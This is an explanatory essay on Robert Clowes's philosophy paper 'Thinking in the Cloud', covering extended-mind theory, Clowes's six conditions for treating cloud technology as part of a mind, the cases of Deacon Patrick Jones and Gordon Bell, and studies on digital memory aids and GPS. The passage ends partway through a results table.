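# Robert Clowes's "Thinking in the Cloud" and the cognitive incorporation of cloud-based technology

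## The question the paper asks and the theory it starts from

Robert Clowes's *Thinking in the Cloud* (2014) is a philosophy of mind paper about smartphones, internet search and other networked services that people rely on to remember and look up information. Clowes, a philosopher at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, asks when such technology becomes part of a person's mind and when it only supports that mind from outside. He concludes that only a few uses of it qualify as parts of a mind.

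Clowes thinks that phones, and the services behind them, are becoming deeply involved in how people think, and he takes seriously the idea that a mind can extend beyond the body. But he concludes that only "quite a restricted range" of the technology may count as part of our minds, not smartphones in general, and he places the rest in the environment. Google Search probably belongs in the environment on his account, even for someone who has customized it and relies on it all day. The two people he offers as real cases, a man with severe amnesia and a researcher who recorded nearly everything he did, both kept searchable records of their own lives and could go back and check them.

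### Otto and his notebook

The extended mind is the thesis that objects outside the body can, under some conditions, literally be parts of a person's mind. This is a stronger claim than that objects such as notebooks help people think, which everybody accepts. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the thesis its standard form in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their view, which they called active externalism, concerns objects that affect a person's present behaviour, so that a change in the object changes what the person does. It differs from an older thesis, due to Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, that the meaning of a thought depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head. Those facts are often a matter of distant history, and two people can differ in them while behaving in exactly the same way.

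Their first example is the computer game Tetris, where the player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape in imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, before they have decided where to put it. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. They argued that if the implant's work would count as thinking, the button's work should too, since it has the same computational structure and the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. The parity principle generalises this argument: if some part of the world does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head, then that part of the world is part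 of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers's second example extends the argument from processing to beliefs, which a sceptic could still place in the head. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He hears of the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for her.

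The natural objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later chapter answering critics, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and reports that it is still the most common response. He answers that one could equally say Inga believed that her memory held the address, consulted it, and then formed a belief about the street. Nobody describes Inga that way, because she uses her memory without needing beliefs about it, and Otto, after years with his notebook, uses it in the same way.

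Clark and Chalmers treat other differences between Otto and Inga similarly. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto has to look up his information, which is slower than remembering, but a person whose biological memory had an unusually slow link to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs. How persuasive this is depends a good deal on what one thinks a belief is. If a belief is whatever plays a certain part in guiding action, the notebook entry has a strong claim to be one. Clark and Chalmers said that the word *ought* to cover Otto's case, whatever ordinary usage may be, because the wider notion would explain more. Their argument is therefore partly a proposal about how to draw a category, and one can follow every step and still doubt that the new category is worth having.

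### Four conditions, later three

Some limit is necessary, or a person would know everything in an unread encyclopaedia in their garage (Clark's example). Clark and Chalmers therefore picked out four features of Otto's case, which Clowes names and turns into conditions on technologies in general. Clark's chapter has a shorter list, which Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, labels availability, trust and accessibility; the set is also nicknamed "trust and glue". The two lists correspond as follows.

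| Condition in Clowes's list | What it asks | Counterpart in Clark's list |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | The technology is nearly always within reach, and the user rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be useful | Availability |
| Facility | The user can get at the information easily and work it into ongoing thought | Accessibility |
| Trust | The user automatically endorses what comes back | Trust |
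| Prior endorsement | The user consciously accepted the information at some time in the past | None |

The fourth condition was omitted deliberately. Clark and Chalmers called its status arguable because people may pick up beliefs through subliminal perception without ever having endorsed them. Clowes agrees that it cannot be an absolute requirement, but he thinks it captures something important and develops his own proposal from it.

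In 1998 the four criteria described what made the notebook such a clear case of belief, and were not a strict test. Talk of belief was supposed to become gradually less apt as these features dropped away. Clowes acknowledges in a note that the criteria were meant mainly as heuristics, and adopts them as a starting point as good as any. That is reasonable, but it means the stricter list he goes on to build is based on a rule of thumb.

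How well the internet meets the conditions has changed with the technology. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected it to fail several of them, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Clark later applied his three criteria to a handful of cases. Otto's notebook met them, but a book in a home library did not, and neither did mobile access to Google, which he thought fell short on trust. A connected phone also fits the wording of the criteria less well than a notebook does. Smart points out that Otto's information travels with the paper it is written on, while a phone without a signal can be useless even in its owner's pocket. For online resources, the information has to be constantly available, and the device matters only as a way to reach it.

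### Tools as scaffolding

The main rival to the extended mind accepts nearly all of the same facts but holds that a tool can support thinking from outside, even transform it, without being part of the mind. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) calls his version the hypothesis of embedded cognition, according to which cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on props and structures outside the organism. He gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. On one theory, the man maintains a detailed inner picture of the room and searches it for a match with his stored image of the friend. On the embedded theory, he can just scan quickly for signs of life, because nothing else in the room is alive. The layout of the room saves his brain a great deal of computation, but it would be odd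 to call the room part of his mind.

Rupert also argues that even if we may well be unable to understand human thinking without studying its surroundings, it doesn't follow that those surroundings are part of the thinking. We can't understand the German invasion of Poland without studying the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that we should prefer the embedded view unless the extended view explains something it cannot, because the embedded view departs less from established ways of thinking about the mind. This is a real disagreement, and it is hard to see any single case settling it, because each side can redescribe the other's examples.

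Clowes notes that even critics such as Rupert grant that an artefact *could* be part of a mind, and he asks which ones are rather than trying to win that argument in general. His main opponent is therefore the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks that true cases exist but are rare. As Clowes presents him, Sterelny compares most cognitive tools to the niches that animals build and live in. In this view, the tools deserve "cognitive credit", a share of the credit for what their users do, but remain part of the environment. The usual word for this is scaffolding. Clowes finds the metaphor awkward because builders take a scaffold down once the wall can stand, whereas people go on needing their maps and phones. He still uses the word, and treats "niche" and "embedding" as rough equivalents.

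The parity principle directs attention to tools that do what the brain does, but many tools are useful because they do what the brain does badly. Ink stays as it was written, while the brain tends to reconstruct the past each time it recalls it. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, Sutton treats many cognitive states and processes as hybrids, spread unevenly over biological and nonbiological parts. Clowes adopts Sutton's complementarity principle, which holds that outside resources are useful because they work differently from the brain. This answers one objection to the extended mind, that notebooks and brains work too differently to belong to one system. It does not show that they do belong to one, and a scaffolding theorist can accept the principle fully.

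### Clowes's terms

The dispute is about what counts as mind, so Clowes needs a definition of cognitive technology that leaves this open. He provisionally defines it as artificial devices that either do things we would call cognitive if a brain did them, or significantly support, extend or complement such things. The second half covers the tools Sutton has in mind, and a device can meet the definition without being part of anyone's mind. Clowes does not include everything that changed how people think. He leaves out cooking, which may have freed our ancestors' time for storytelling and invention, to keep the subject manageable.

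Clowes uses "O-Memory", short for organic memory, for the varied systems by which human beings and their brains retain, organise and use what they know. "E-Memory" covers the varied digital devices and systems that do similar work by replacing, extending or augmenting organic memory. Examples are an archive of one's own photographs and a calendar program that reminds its owner of a meeting. Clowes cautions that human memory was already far from purely natural before E-Memory, since writing, counting systems and trained memory techniques had been reshaping it for thousands of years. "Cloud-Tech" refers to networked data services together with the phones, tablets and wearable devices that reach them. It carries E-Memory, and its services also track their users and adjust to them.

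Most misreadings of the paper come from confusing incorporation with being part of a mind. Incorporation is the degree to which someone's thinking has come to rely on a technology. It ranges from tools a person uses rarely and for one special purpose to those a person relies on almost inevitably, where it is hard to draw a line between user and device. Clowes illustrates the move toward deeper incorporation with a search of his own. Trying to recall Roxy Music's drummer, he typed "drummer roxy mudic" and got the name Paul Thompson in 0.3 seconds, despite the misspelling. He says that typing such a query has become an ordinary part of recollecting for millions of people. This claim is about habit, and he adds in a footnote that even a deeply incorporated technology may be better regarded as scaffolding rather than part of the mind. Much of the paper depends on that footnote.

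### From the conference paper to the article

Clowes already discussed E-Memory and O-Memory in *Hybrid Memory, Cognitive Technology and Self*, which he presented at a joint congress of two computing-and-philosophy societies in 2012, but he sidestepped the question of what is part of the mind. He took it up in a companion article, *The Cognitive Integration of E-Memory* (2013). He thought the new technology's capacity to record almost everything, and the ease with which people absorb it into what they are doing, favoured deep incorporation. But the services also reorganise their contents by themselves and mix one person's data with everyone else's, which he thought counted against it. He found these considerations too evenly balanced and thought it premature to decide. *Thinking in the Cloud* was submitted to the journal *Philosophy and Technology* two months after that article appeared,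 and was published online in May 2014 and in print in 2015. In it he reaches a decision by adding two conditions to the original four: one from Sterelny, about how closely tool and user have adapted to each other, and one of his own, about the user's ability to check and correct the tool.

When Clowes was writing, Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell had promised in *Total Recall* that complete digital records of a life would bring a new kind of self-knowledge, while Nicholas Carr had argued that the internet was making people distracted and intellectually lazy. Clowes answered Carr in the 2013 article by calling the evidence slight and by asking whose abilities one should measure. When knowledge moves from a brain into a phone, the person seems to have lost something if the phone is only a tool, but if the phone is part of the person, the knowledge has only moved within them. The boundary question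 therefore looks more practical than it first appears, but its link to whether technology diminishes people is looser than Clowes sometimes suggests. He concedes that an embedded theorist like Rupert can also deny that handing arithmetic to a calculator diminishes anybody.

Chalmers had become less cautious since 1998. In a foreword to one of Clark's books, he wrote of his iPhone that "Parts of it have become parts of me." His reasons were close to the original ones. He carried the phone everywhere, relied on it and automatically endorsed at least some of the information he got from it. Clowes quoted the remark in 2013 and asked whether Chalmers was right or the phone was still just a smart tool.

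## The conceptual argument: six conditions and the case of Cloud-Otto

Only Otto writes in his notebook, and its entries stay as he wrote them. A phone that draws on online services is a different kind of object. Before asking whether it can be part of anyone's mind, Clowes identifies four features that make it new, which he calls totality, practical incorporability, autonomy and entanglement.

### Four features of cloud technology

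Totality is the capacity to record almost everything. People who keep a diary or carry a camera choose what to preserve, whereas someone who wears an automatic camera, as the researcher Gordon Bell did, records by default and must make an effort to leave anything out. Clowes suspects that the total record is an illusion, because it is unclear what a total view of oneself would be or how anyone could absorb it.

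Practical incorporability is how readily people can make a technology part of their everyday thinking. It depends heavily on transparency-in-use, an idea that goes back to Martin Heidegger's example of the hammer, whose practised user attends to the job and stops noticing the tool. Clowes's example is Google Search, which many office workers were already using dozens of times a day. Besides finding a service easy to use, people have to find it dependable and feel comfortable letting it inform decisions that matter to them.

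An autonomous store processes its contents as well as keeping them. Google, again the example, holds pointers to web pages along with ratings of them and constantly re-sorts these, and its engineers keep changing the sorting algorithms. The same query can return a different answer next month, and the user will usually not know why.

Entanglement means that the meaning and prominence of one person's data depend on what many other people do. Wikipedia's entanglement is fairly simple because many people write it and all of them see the same page. On Facebook, each user sees something different. EdgeRank, the algorithm that ordered the news feed when Clowes first wrote about it, supposedly ranked items by the viewer's interest in the person posting, the item's popularity and its age. A click worked as a vote to make an item more prominent. By 2013 there were reports of as many as 100,000 factors,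 which Clowes thought might be a wild exaggeration of a real trend. Facebook kept the formula secret, and most users did not know how many of their friends' posts they never saw. Clowes asks what happens when somebody uses such a feed as people once used a diary, since other people's clicks help determine which entries reappear, even though the entries may record the most personal events in the user's life.

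Totality and incorporability make a tool more involved in a person's thinking. Autonomy and entanglement count against the tool being part of that person's mind, and in his 2013 article Clowes compared their effects to memory tampering. If a company alters its algorithm, or another user alters an entry, something that serves as a person's memory has changed without their knowledge, even if nobody meant any harm. A person can therefore come to rely more on a tool while the case for calling it part of them gets weaker.

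Autonomy can also support the case for incorporation. It lets a service do things the brain cannot, which gives people a further reason to rely on it. It also makes the service more like a brain than a notebook is, since biological memory reworks its contents too, and on the parity principle that resemblance ought to help. Clowes acknowledges the resemblance but replies that the trouble probably has little to do with the technology itself and comes from the companies behind it, whose interests are likely to differ from their users'. This is a better reply than an appeal to hidden workings alone, because the brain's workings are hidden as well.

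### The original conditions on a phone

A smartphone easily meets the constancy condition, except when its battery is flat or it loses signal. It meets the facility condition almost as easily. Smart and his colleagues objected that a typical web page surrounds the useful fact with material that is awkward to use in the middle of a task. Clowes answered that apps, such as map apps, increasingly deliver small pieces of information suited to the task.

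The trust condition is also easy to meet, which Clowes sees as its flaw. Many people accept whatever they find on Google Search or Wikipedia. If automatic endorsement is what matters, a person who believes everything he reads online has a more extended mind than someone who uses the same sites but checks them, even where the sites work against the believer's interests. Clowes called this the paradox of credulity.

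One repair would be to require that the information actually be reliable, but Clowes gives an example that suggests reliability is not enough. A neural implant recommends the cheapest place nearby for lunch, and it is generally right, but about one suggestion in ten is an unlabelled advertisement. People might go on using the implant, but they would be unlikely to regard it as part of themselves, because we generally assume that the parts of our minds work in our own interest. Clowes then raises the objection that people deceive and sabotage themselves, and the processes responsible still belong to them. He answers that we are charitable towards thoughts our own minds produce and would probably be less so if somebody else partly determined them. That seems right as a prediction of how people would react, but it does not quite show that the thoughts would not be theirs.

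Record and Miller, in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, reach a similar result by considering drivers who navigate by phone. Skilled drivers look over the route before setting off and compare the phone's instructions with the road signs. When they leave the route to buy fuel, they ignore its instructions to turn round. The drivers who come closest to trusting the phone automatically are those who follow its directions into the sea. Under the trust condition, the phone is therefore part of the careless driver's mind but not the careful driver's. Record and Miller conclude that the condition must be dropped, whereas Clowes keeps it and adds to it.

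The condition of prior endorsement is hard to apply because it is unclear what the user has endorsed. Otto accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but nobody can have accepted in advance the wording of a Wikipedia article that a stranger rewrote this morning, and readers use Wikipedia partly because people keep it up to date. Clowes wonders whether the user should endorse a product, a process or a software company. A blanket endorsement of any of these would cover individual items that nobody should believe. Record and Miller point out that when an algorithm generates the result, there may be nobody who has endorsed it.

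Dropping the prior endorsement condition without replacing it creates a problem, which Record and Miller illustrate with a case of Rupert's. Otto can always reach a directory-assistance operator and believes every number she gives him. He meets the other three conditions, so he would already know everyone's phone number. Some condition has to rule this out, and Clowes keeps one part of prior endorsement, the idea that the user bears some responsibility for what the resource contains.

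### Sterelny's fifth condition

Sterelny also thought the original conditions were too easy to meet. As Clowes states the extra condition, users must have customised the tool to their own way of working (personalisation), and their mental routines must have changed to incorporate the customised tool (entrenchment).

Sterelny uses the London Tube map as an example of a resource that does not count as part of anyone's mind. People trust it because millions of passengers find their way by it, and any passenger can use any copy. Clowes calls resources like this, which many people build and draw on, the "Cognitive Commons", a name Dror and Harnad (2008) gave the web in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*. Dror and Harnad hold that only conscious, felt states are cognitive, and they think a mind spread beyond the brain is about as plausible as a migraine spread across the US government.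 Clowes cannot adopt their reasons, because they would also exclude Otto's notebook from his mind.

Clowes follows Sterelny in testing whether someone has entrenched a tool by imagining a swap with another user of the same system. Two passengers can exchange Tube maps without noticing, but for Deacon Patrick Jones, the man with amnesia, exchanging his electronic notes for someone else's might be catastrophic. The test needs care with online services because much of the customisation belongs to an account rather than a handset, so a person who buys an identical phone and signs in may lose almost nothing. Passing the test is also not conclusive. Two people who swapped address books in 1950 would have struggled, and a scaffolding theorist can say that this shows only how much they relied on the books.

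Clowes applies the condition to his own Samsung phone. He had moved the apps he wanted most to the central screen and used the email app almost hourly. He photographed things whose appearance he was afraid of forgetting, sometimes adding a reminder so that he could stop thinking about them for a while. Google also recorded his searches and used them to choose what to show him. He finds that the phone easily meets the personalisation half of the condition, and that he has entrenched it to the extent that he has come to rely on these arrangements.

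This treats two kinds of personalisation as one. Clowes arranged the screens himself, but Google tailored the information by watching what he did. He values Sterelny's condition because it brings out the active part a person plays in making a resource his own, and being watched involves little activity of that kind. If a close fit produced by someone else's tailoring is enough to meet the fifth condition, then something further has to distinguish a tool that a person has made his own from one that a company has fitted to him.

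### Cloud-Otto and the shared map

Clowes finds the further condition by reworking a borrowed thought experiment. In *Towards a Philosophy of the Web*, Halpin, Clark and Wheeler (2010) replaced Otto's notebook with a handheld device that shows a map on the web, and gave Inga access to the same map. They argued that because both depend on the same representation and use it in the same way, the two share some of the same cognitive state. Clowes, who calls this character Cloud-Otto, is not persuaded. Two people might use identical printed maps, and the map would then partly fix what their thoughts are about, but it would be strange to call the paper part of anyone's mental state. He thinks the example may show only that Cloud-Otto and Inga share some mental contents, which would be just the older externalism about meaning.

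In the second version, the map is a kind of wiki that users can annotate and correct. Inga finds that building work has closed the museum's main entrance and that the way in is now a block away, so she corrects the map. Otto, a few minutes behind her, receives the correction on his device almost at once and walks to the right door. Without it, he would have ended up, confused, at a building site. Halpin and colleagues say that the pair now have a collective cognitive state that changes as the map does.

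Clowes agrees that the map deserves some of the credit for Otto's arrival. But if the map really is part of Otto's mind, he argues, Otto's cognitive states can change without him doing, thinking or intending anything. When Inga typed something, Otto's standing belief about a door changed. With the notebook, Otto controlled the changes. He wrote the entries and crossed them out, and he could presumably recognise his own handwriting and so notice if someone had interfered. Cloud-Otto has little control over changes to the map and may not even notice them. Even if the map flagged every change, Clowes adds, the flags might stop Otto from using it without thinking. Otto has to trust that the map is reliable, which makes him "quite a passive onlooker" on the technology he uses.

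We ordinarily think of a mind as a unity that governs itself, and Clowes doubts that something with so little control over its parts would count as a single mind. He therefore proposes a sixth condition, epistemic possession, under which a technology is a proper part of an agent only if it is "minimally cognitively penetrable, policable and revisable by that agent". The table applies all six conditions, using Clowes's own view of each case where he gives one.

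| Condition | Otto's notebook | The wiki-map | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Met | Met while there is a connection | Met while there is a connection |
| Facility | Met | Met | Met |
| Trust | Met | Met | Met by many users, often uncritically |
| Prior endorsement | Met, entry by entry | At most for the service as a whole | At most for the service as a whole |
| Personalisation and entrenchment | Met | Possible for the interface, doubtful for the contents | Can be met by a heavy user |
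| Epistemic possession | Met | Too little | Not met |

### Whether the map isolates the new condition

The example supports a sixth condition only if Cloud-Otto passes the other five. Clowes says that Cloud-Otto could, because he might reach the map through a highly customised interface on which he relies heavily. But a few pages later, applying the swap test, Clowes says that Cloud-Otto and Cloud-Inga could exchange equipment without the damage that Jones would suffer, because the map is "relatively interchangeable" and serves a great many people. In that case Cloud-Otto already fails the fifth condition, and the example does not show that a sixth is needed.

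One can reconcile the two passages by separating the interface from the map behind it. The interface may be Otto's own, and he would miss it. But the information about the entrance, which was supposed to be his belief, is in the map, and the map is as public as the Tube map. So the case does not isolate epistemic possession very well. Clowes's example of a Facebook feed used as a diary is better. Its contents are about the user's own life and nobody else sees the same selection, so a swap would harm the user, but a secret formula determines what the feed shows. A heavy user's Google Search would also work. Clowes says late in the article that such a system may be closed to its user's scrutiny and intervention even when the user has deeply personalised and entrenched it.

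A second difficulty is that Clowes describes the map as something Otto cannot revise, but Halpin and colleagues introduced it as a site where users add corrections, and nothing in their story stops Otto from adding his own. They also note that Wikipedia has sophisticated ways of tracking who contributed what, though some collaborative sites have none. A wiki with a full edit history is in one respect easier to check for changes than a notebook, where a torn-out page leaves no record of what was on it. The real difference between the map and the notebook seems to be that everybody else can revise the map too. Clowes comes close to this point when he says that Cloud-Otto is not the principal agent of change in his own resources. But requiring Otto to be the principal agent of change is stricter than the condition as worded, which a well-designed wiki might satisfy.

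Record and Miller also raise a worry about the philosopher Tom Roberts's proposal that people must be able to take responsibility for information stored outside them. They argue that this conflicts with the trust condition, because responsible users often have to be sceptical of such information. Clark had conceded that if Otto began double-checking his notebook, it would stop counting straightforwardly as part of him. Clowes keeps the trust condition, so the worry applies to him too. He would answer that possession requires only the ability to check when needed. This answer works for the notebook, which Otto hardly ever has reason to doubt, but much less well for a navigation app if careful drivers check it on ordinary journeys.

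### What has to be penetrable, and how far

Clowes uses "penetrable" in at least two senses. Otto's notebook is penetrable because he can read it, spot changes and work out what happened. Jones can search his notes and find out how a piece of information got there. In both cases the user can inspect the contents and their history. But Clowes also says the term means that the mechanisms are at least partly open to scrutiny, and he counts it in Bell's favour that Bell and his team built the system Bell uses.

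If users have to understand the mechanism, hardly anyone except its builders will qualify, and Jones, who relies on commercial software, probably won't. If access to the contents is enough, a great deal will qualify, including most people's email archives. Google Search might then do better than Clowes wants, since anybody can open the page it returns and check the answer. Perhaps the most workable reading lies in between, and requires that the user can find out why a given item is there. Otto can say that he wrote it, whereas someone looking at a list of search results can't tell why the top one came first, even if they can judge whether it is true.

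The brain poses a problem for all of these readings. Jerry Fodor argued that perception runs in modules largely closed to introspection, and nobody can inspect how they recall a name. Dror and Harnad observe that retrieving a word from memory feels much the same as retrieving it through Google, because in both cases we are aware of the result but not of the process that produced it. If impenetrable parts of the brain are parts of the mind, then under the parity principle it seems we cannot exclude a search engine for being impenetrable.

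Clowes replies that penetration is only ever partial and that many core resources inside the head may be quite closed. Still, we typically have some sense of why we drew an inference or made up our minds, and we can often revise what we believe. He thinks this is part of what makes each of us a single agent. But this describes a whole person, while the condition applies to one component at a time. Being able to give reasons for some of my opinions does not make my visual system penetrable. Clowes later suggests that a service like Google Search is at best comparable to a perceptual system and not to the core of the mind, and concedes that many supporters of the extended mind will resist the distinction. But perceptual systems are still parts of the mind, so the comparison does not obviously exclude the search engine.

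His earlier point about interests gives him a stronger reply. Record and Miller report Sterelny's argument that organisms can generally rely on their innate channels of information, which natural selection has made reliable, but must guard external ones, because others can reach them and may gain by deceiving. This is a reason to demand scrutiny of a search engine and not of the visual cortex. It would also explain why, as Clowes allows near the end, a resource that depends on people the user trusts or is close to might still be part of an extended mind. A husband can inspect his wife's memory much less than readers can inspect a wiki's edit history. If her memory can qualify and the wiki cannot, then it matters not only how much the user can inspect, but also who else can influence the resource and what they want.

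Clowes does not settle how penetrable an outside resource must be to count convincingly as part of a mind, and he admits in a note that this is "a problem here". A private notebook clearly meets the condition, and a secret ranking formula clearly fails it. An email archive lies between them. Its owner wrote half of it and can read all of it, but reaches it through a search function that the provider can change overnight.

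## The evidence from users and experiments

Clowes suspected that thought experiments about maps would not persuade a sceptic, partly because search and email may not look like mental operations. Remembering does look like one, so he took his positive cases from two men who used digital records to remember their own lives.

### Deacon Patrick Jones

A traumatic brain injury left Jones with anterograde amnesia, so he has great difficulty forming new long-term memories. He also has trouble using the ones he already had. He told the psychologist Gary Marcus that when his children come through the door, "I don't know whether they will be three or thirty". He has nevertheless become ordained since the worst of his memory loss, and he looks after a ministry and edits a blog.

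Jones relies on two programs that he can access from his computer, phone or tablet. He uses Evernote, a note-taking program, to record what has happened to him, and Curio, a program for diagramming linked ideas, to work through problems. Clowes compares Evernote to autobiographical memory and Curio to working memory, the short-term store that keeps things in mind while people think.

When Marcus emailed him, Jones had no idea who Marcus was or why they were in touch, and the earlier messages in the email didn't help much. He searched his computer for Marcus's name and found a note he had written about who Marcus was, why they were talking and who had introduced them, with a log of their exchanges. Jones could then carry on the conversation.

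Clowes thinks Jones meets the fifth condition, the close fit between tool and user, because he has recorded his life and reasoning in the programs and depends on them every day. He meets the sixth because he can search his notes and work out how and why something got into them. He also uses the notes to check the reasoning behind his earlier decisions and reconsider them, which he couldn't do with only a reminder of what he had decided. Clowes gives this use the most weight.

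Clowes concedes that his account of Jones, which comes from a blog and interviews, is "something less than the gold standard of scientific enquiry". Such material can show how Jones uses his notes and how he thinks of them, but not how much of his recovery he owes to them rather than to his family, his routines or the abilities he kept.

### Gordon Bell and MyLifeBits

Bell, a Microsoft researcher in his seventies, first digitised his own books and articles, then tried to record everything he saw and heard. He wore a SenseCam, a camera that hung around his neck and took pictures automatically every few seconds or when it detected a face. MyLifeBits, the system he built with Jim Gemmell and others, stored the pictures alongside his conversations, documents and web pages, and labelled most of them automatically. Bell could watch a whole day as a sped-up film, or search for what he had been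 reading or whom he had met.

It matters to Clowes that Bell goes back to these recordings and uses them in his current thinking, because just owning them would not give Bell self-knowledge. The SenseCam takes pictures from Bell's physical point of view, but Clowes does not think this makes them part of Bell's outlook on the world. Bell has also come to rely on the system, though perhaps less than Jones relies on his.

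Bell meets the sixth condition unusually well because he and his team built MyLifeBits. He knows what its algorithms are for and how they work, so he has good grounds for judging how far to trust them. Clowes thinks a user who knew little about the system could not have such well-founded trust in it, even if they claimed to. So the same software could be part of Bell's mind but only a tool for someone else. Having built the system also makes Bell a poor guide to ordinary users, who rarely write the software they use to remember things. Jones is a better guide because he wrote neither of his programs.

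MyLifeBits could also recognise a colleague's face in the corridor and supply her name, the date of their last meeting or the contents of an email from her, all of which Bell might once have known. It could search the internet too, and tell him things about her that he had never known. Clowes counts this as augmenting Bell's memory, and still treats the system as part of Bell's mind because Bell has fitted it to himself and understands it well. But these reasons don't seem to apply to the search results. Bell built the face recognition, but a stranger may have written the web page the day before, and Clowes excluded Otto's shared map for much the same reason. It would be more consistent to count Bell's own recordings as part of his mind and the web pages as part of his environment.

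The two cases show that real people, using technology that already existed, could plausibly meet all the conditions. But because Clowes chose men who fit the conditions, the cases can't show that the conditions are right. He also argues that both men, and Jones especially, make more sense as agents when we consider them together with their devices. This is a good reason to study Jones and his notes as one system. However, a violinist's movements also make little sense without the violin, and we don't conclude from this that the violin is part of the violinist.

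### The objection from slow integration

Suppose MyLifeBits records that a colleague has moved to another city. If Bell remembered this himself, it might come to mind as he planned lunch with her. The entry in MyLifeBits doesn't affect his plans until he sees or hears it. The objection is that beliefs inside a head can influence one another quickly and freely, which philosophers call inferential promiscuity, whereas information in an outside store has to pass through the senses, which are slower. Even if the store draws clever inferences itself, Bell receives only the results.

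Clowes first replies that parts of the brain are sealed off too, such as the perceptual modules that Fodor described. This reply does not help much with memory, because Fodor contrasted those modules with a general store of knowledge that is in principle open to all our central reasoning. Bell's recordings are supposed to extend that general store.

His second reply is that we should allow more time for integration. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark imagined a subscriber to the Mambo Chicken Bot, a program that finds weird and exotic things on the web. The bot has been learning about his tastes and contributing to them for thirty-five years, since he was five and had just fallen in love with astrophysical oddities. After feeling flat and uninspired for a while, he discovers that the bot has not been working for three months. Clowes suggests that a tool like this might become part of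 a person over months or years, even if it never exchanges information with the brain at the brain's own speed.

The bot has clearly influenced the man deeply, but the objection was about whether a stored fact can affect other beliefs when it is relevant, not about a slow influence on someone's taste. Losing touch with an old friend could leave the same gap. Clowes is unsure whether the bot meets his sixth condition, because its user notices only indirectly what it contributes. He allows that systems of this kind may be better described as a "very intimate cognitive niche".

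### Enhancement and diminishment

Clowes imagines a man with a chip in his gut that measures alcohol and warns him when he has drunk a dangerous amount or is carrying his car keys. If the chip is part of the man, he has better control of his drinking, but if it is an external aid, he may have lost the ability to notice that he is getting drunk. Clowes uses the example to show how the boundary of the mind affects whether technology enhances or diminishes a person.

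Both sides can agree on what happens with the chip and what would happen without it, but they disagree about which of these shows how capable *he* is. Clowes expects real cases to be less clear-cut than this one. He adds that handing a task to a device may free a person for something more valuable, and that which abilities are worth keeping is an ethical question.

Clowes also rejects the zero-sum view, on which the brain loses whatever a device takes over. He accepts that people may come to remember less of some kinds of information unaided. But because people tend to adopt tools that do what the brain does badly, he expects the brain and the device to divide the work in complicated ways. His example is satellite navigation. When he used it to drive around Lisbon, he became familiar with the city's layout over a period of weeks, even though the device lets a driver type in an address and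 set off without planning a route. Eventually he no longer needed it for his more common destinations.

Daniel Schacter, a memory researcher at Harvard, is similarly relaxed in the Harvard Gazette's *Are Google and smartphones degrading our memories?* (2021). He thinks technology can affect memory by distracting people, but that fears of it ruining our ability to remember are overblown.

### Cameras, notes and saved files

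The strongest evidence against a zero-sum view comes from a single patient, Mrs B, who had a severe memory impairment after limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. In a study by Berry and colleagues (2007), she wore a SenseCam during significant events and afterwards went through the pictures with her husband. She could then recall about 80 per cent of recent events, compared with about 49 per cent when she used a written diary, and she still remembered them up to three months after last seeing the pictures.

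The camera therefore strengthened the memory in her head. This fits well with a scaffolding theory, because Mrs B could stop looking at the pictures and keep the memories, whereas Jones has to keep going back to his notes. A study of one patient also can't show how a healthy person would respond. In Clowes's description of the study, the benefit came from the pictures combined with the conversations with her husband.

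For people without such impairments, Clowes cites an experiment by Kalnikaite and Whittaker (2008). Participants tried to remember details of stories unaided, with notes on paper, or with ChittyChatty, a digital notebook that also recorded the story. Both kinds of notes helped, and ChittyChatty helped somewhat more than paper. People used the notes mainly when they were unsure of their memory, whereas Otto consults his notebook routinely.

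Kalnikaite and other colleagues later asked people to recall a day some weeks earlier, using either SenseCam pictures or a trail of their movements on a map. Those with pictures tended to report rich memories, while those with the trail tended to say they knew or guessed what they had done. As Clowes points out, the participants generally described the technology as a cue to remembering, whereas Jones speaks of his programs as part of his mind. The difference might come from Jones's years of use, or from how much control he has over his notes. But how people talk about a device is weak evidence of what it is, and here that evidence is mixed.

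In the best-known experiments in this area, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported that difficult trivia questions made people think of the internet. They measured this with a priming test, in which people's responses to related words indicate whether an idea is on their minds. They also found that people remembered information less well if they believed a computer had saved it, and that people who expected to be able to look something up were more likely to remember where it was than what it said. Clowes took these results as support for Clark's principle that people solve problems with whatever mix of inner and outer resources gives an acceptable result for the least effort.

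The Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, failed to reproduce the priming result in 2018. The result about saved files has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information if they regarded the saving process as reliable. So people seem to make less effort to learn what they expect to find again. This is very different from the atrophy that Clowes was arguing against, because participants could still learn the information and remembered more of it when they expected to lose it.

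### Navigation aids and spatial memory

Navigation is a better test of atrophy because people use the same aid for years. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined 18 in a meta-analysis. They separated what people know about a place, how well they find their way, and how good they think their sense of direction is. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, and a negative number means more GPS use goes with a lower score.

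| Outcome | Combined correlation (95% interval) | Experiments comparing GPS with another method |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment, such as pointing to places or drawing a map | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) | Two found GPS users worse, two better, two no different |
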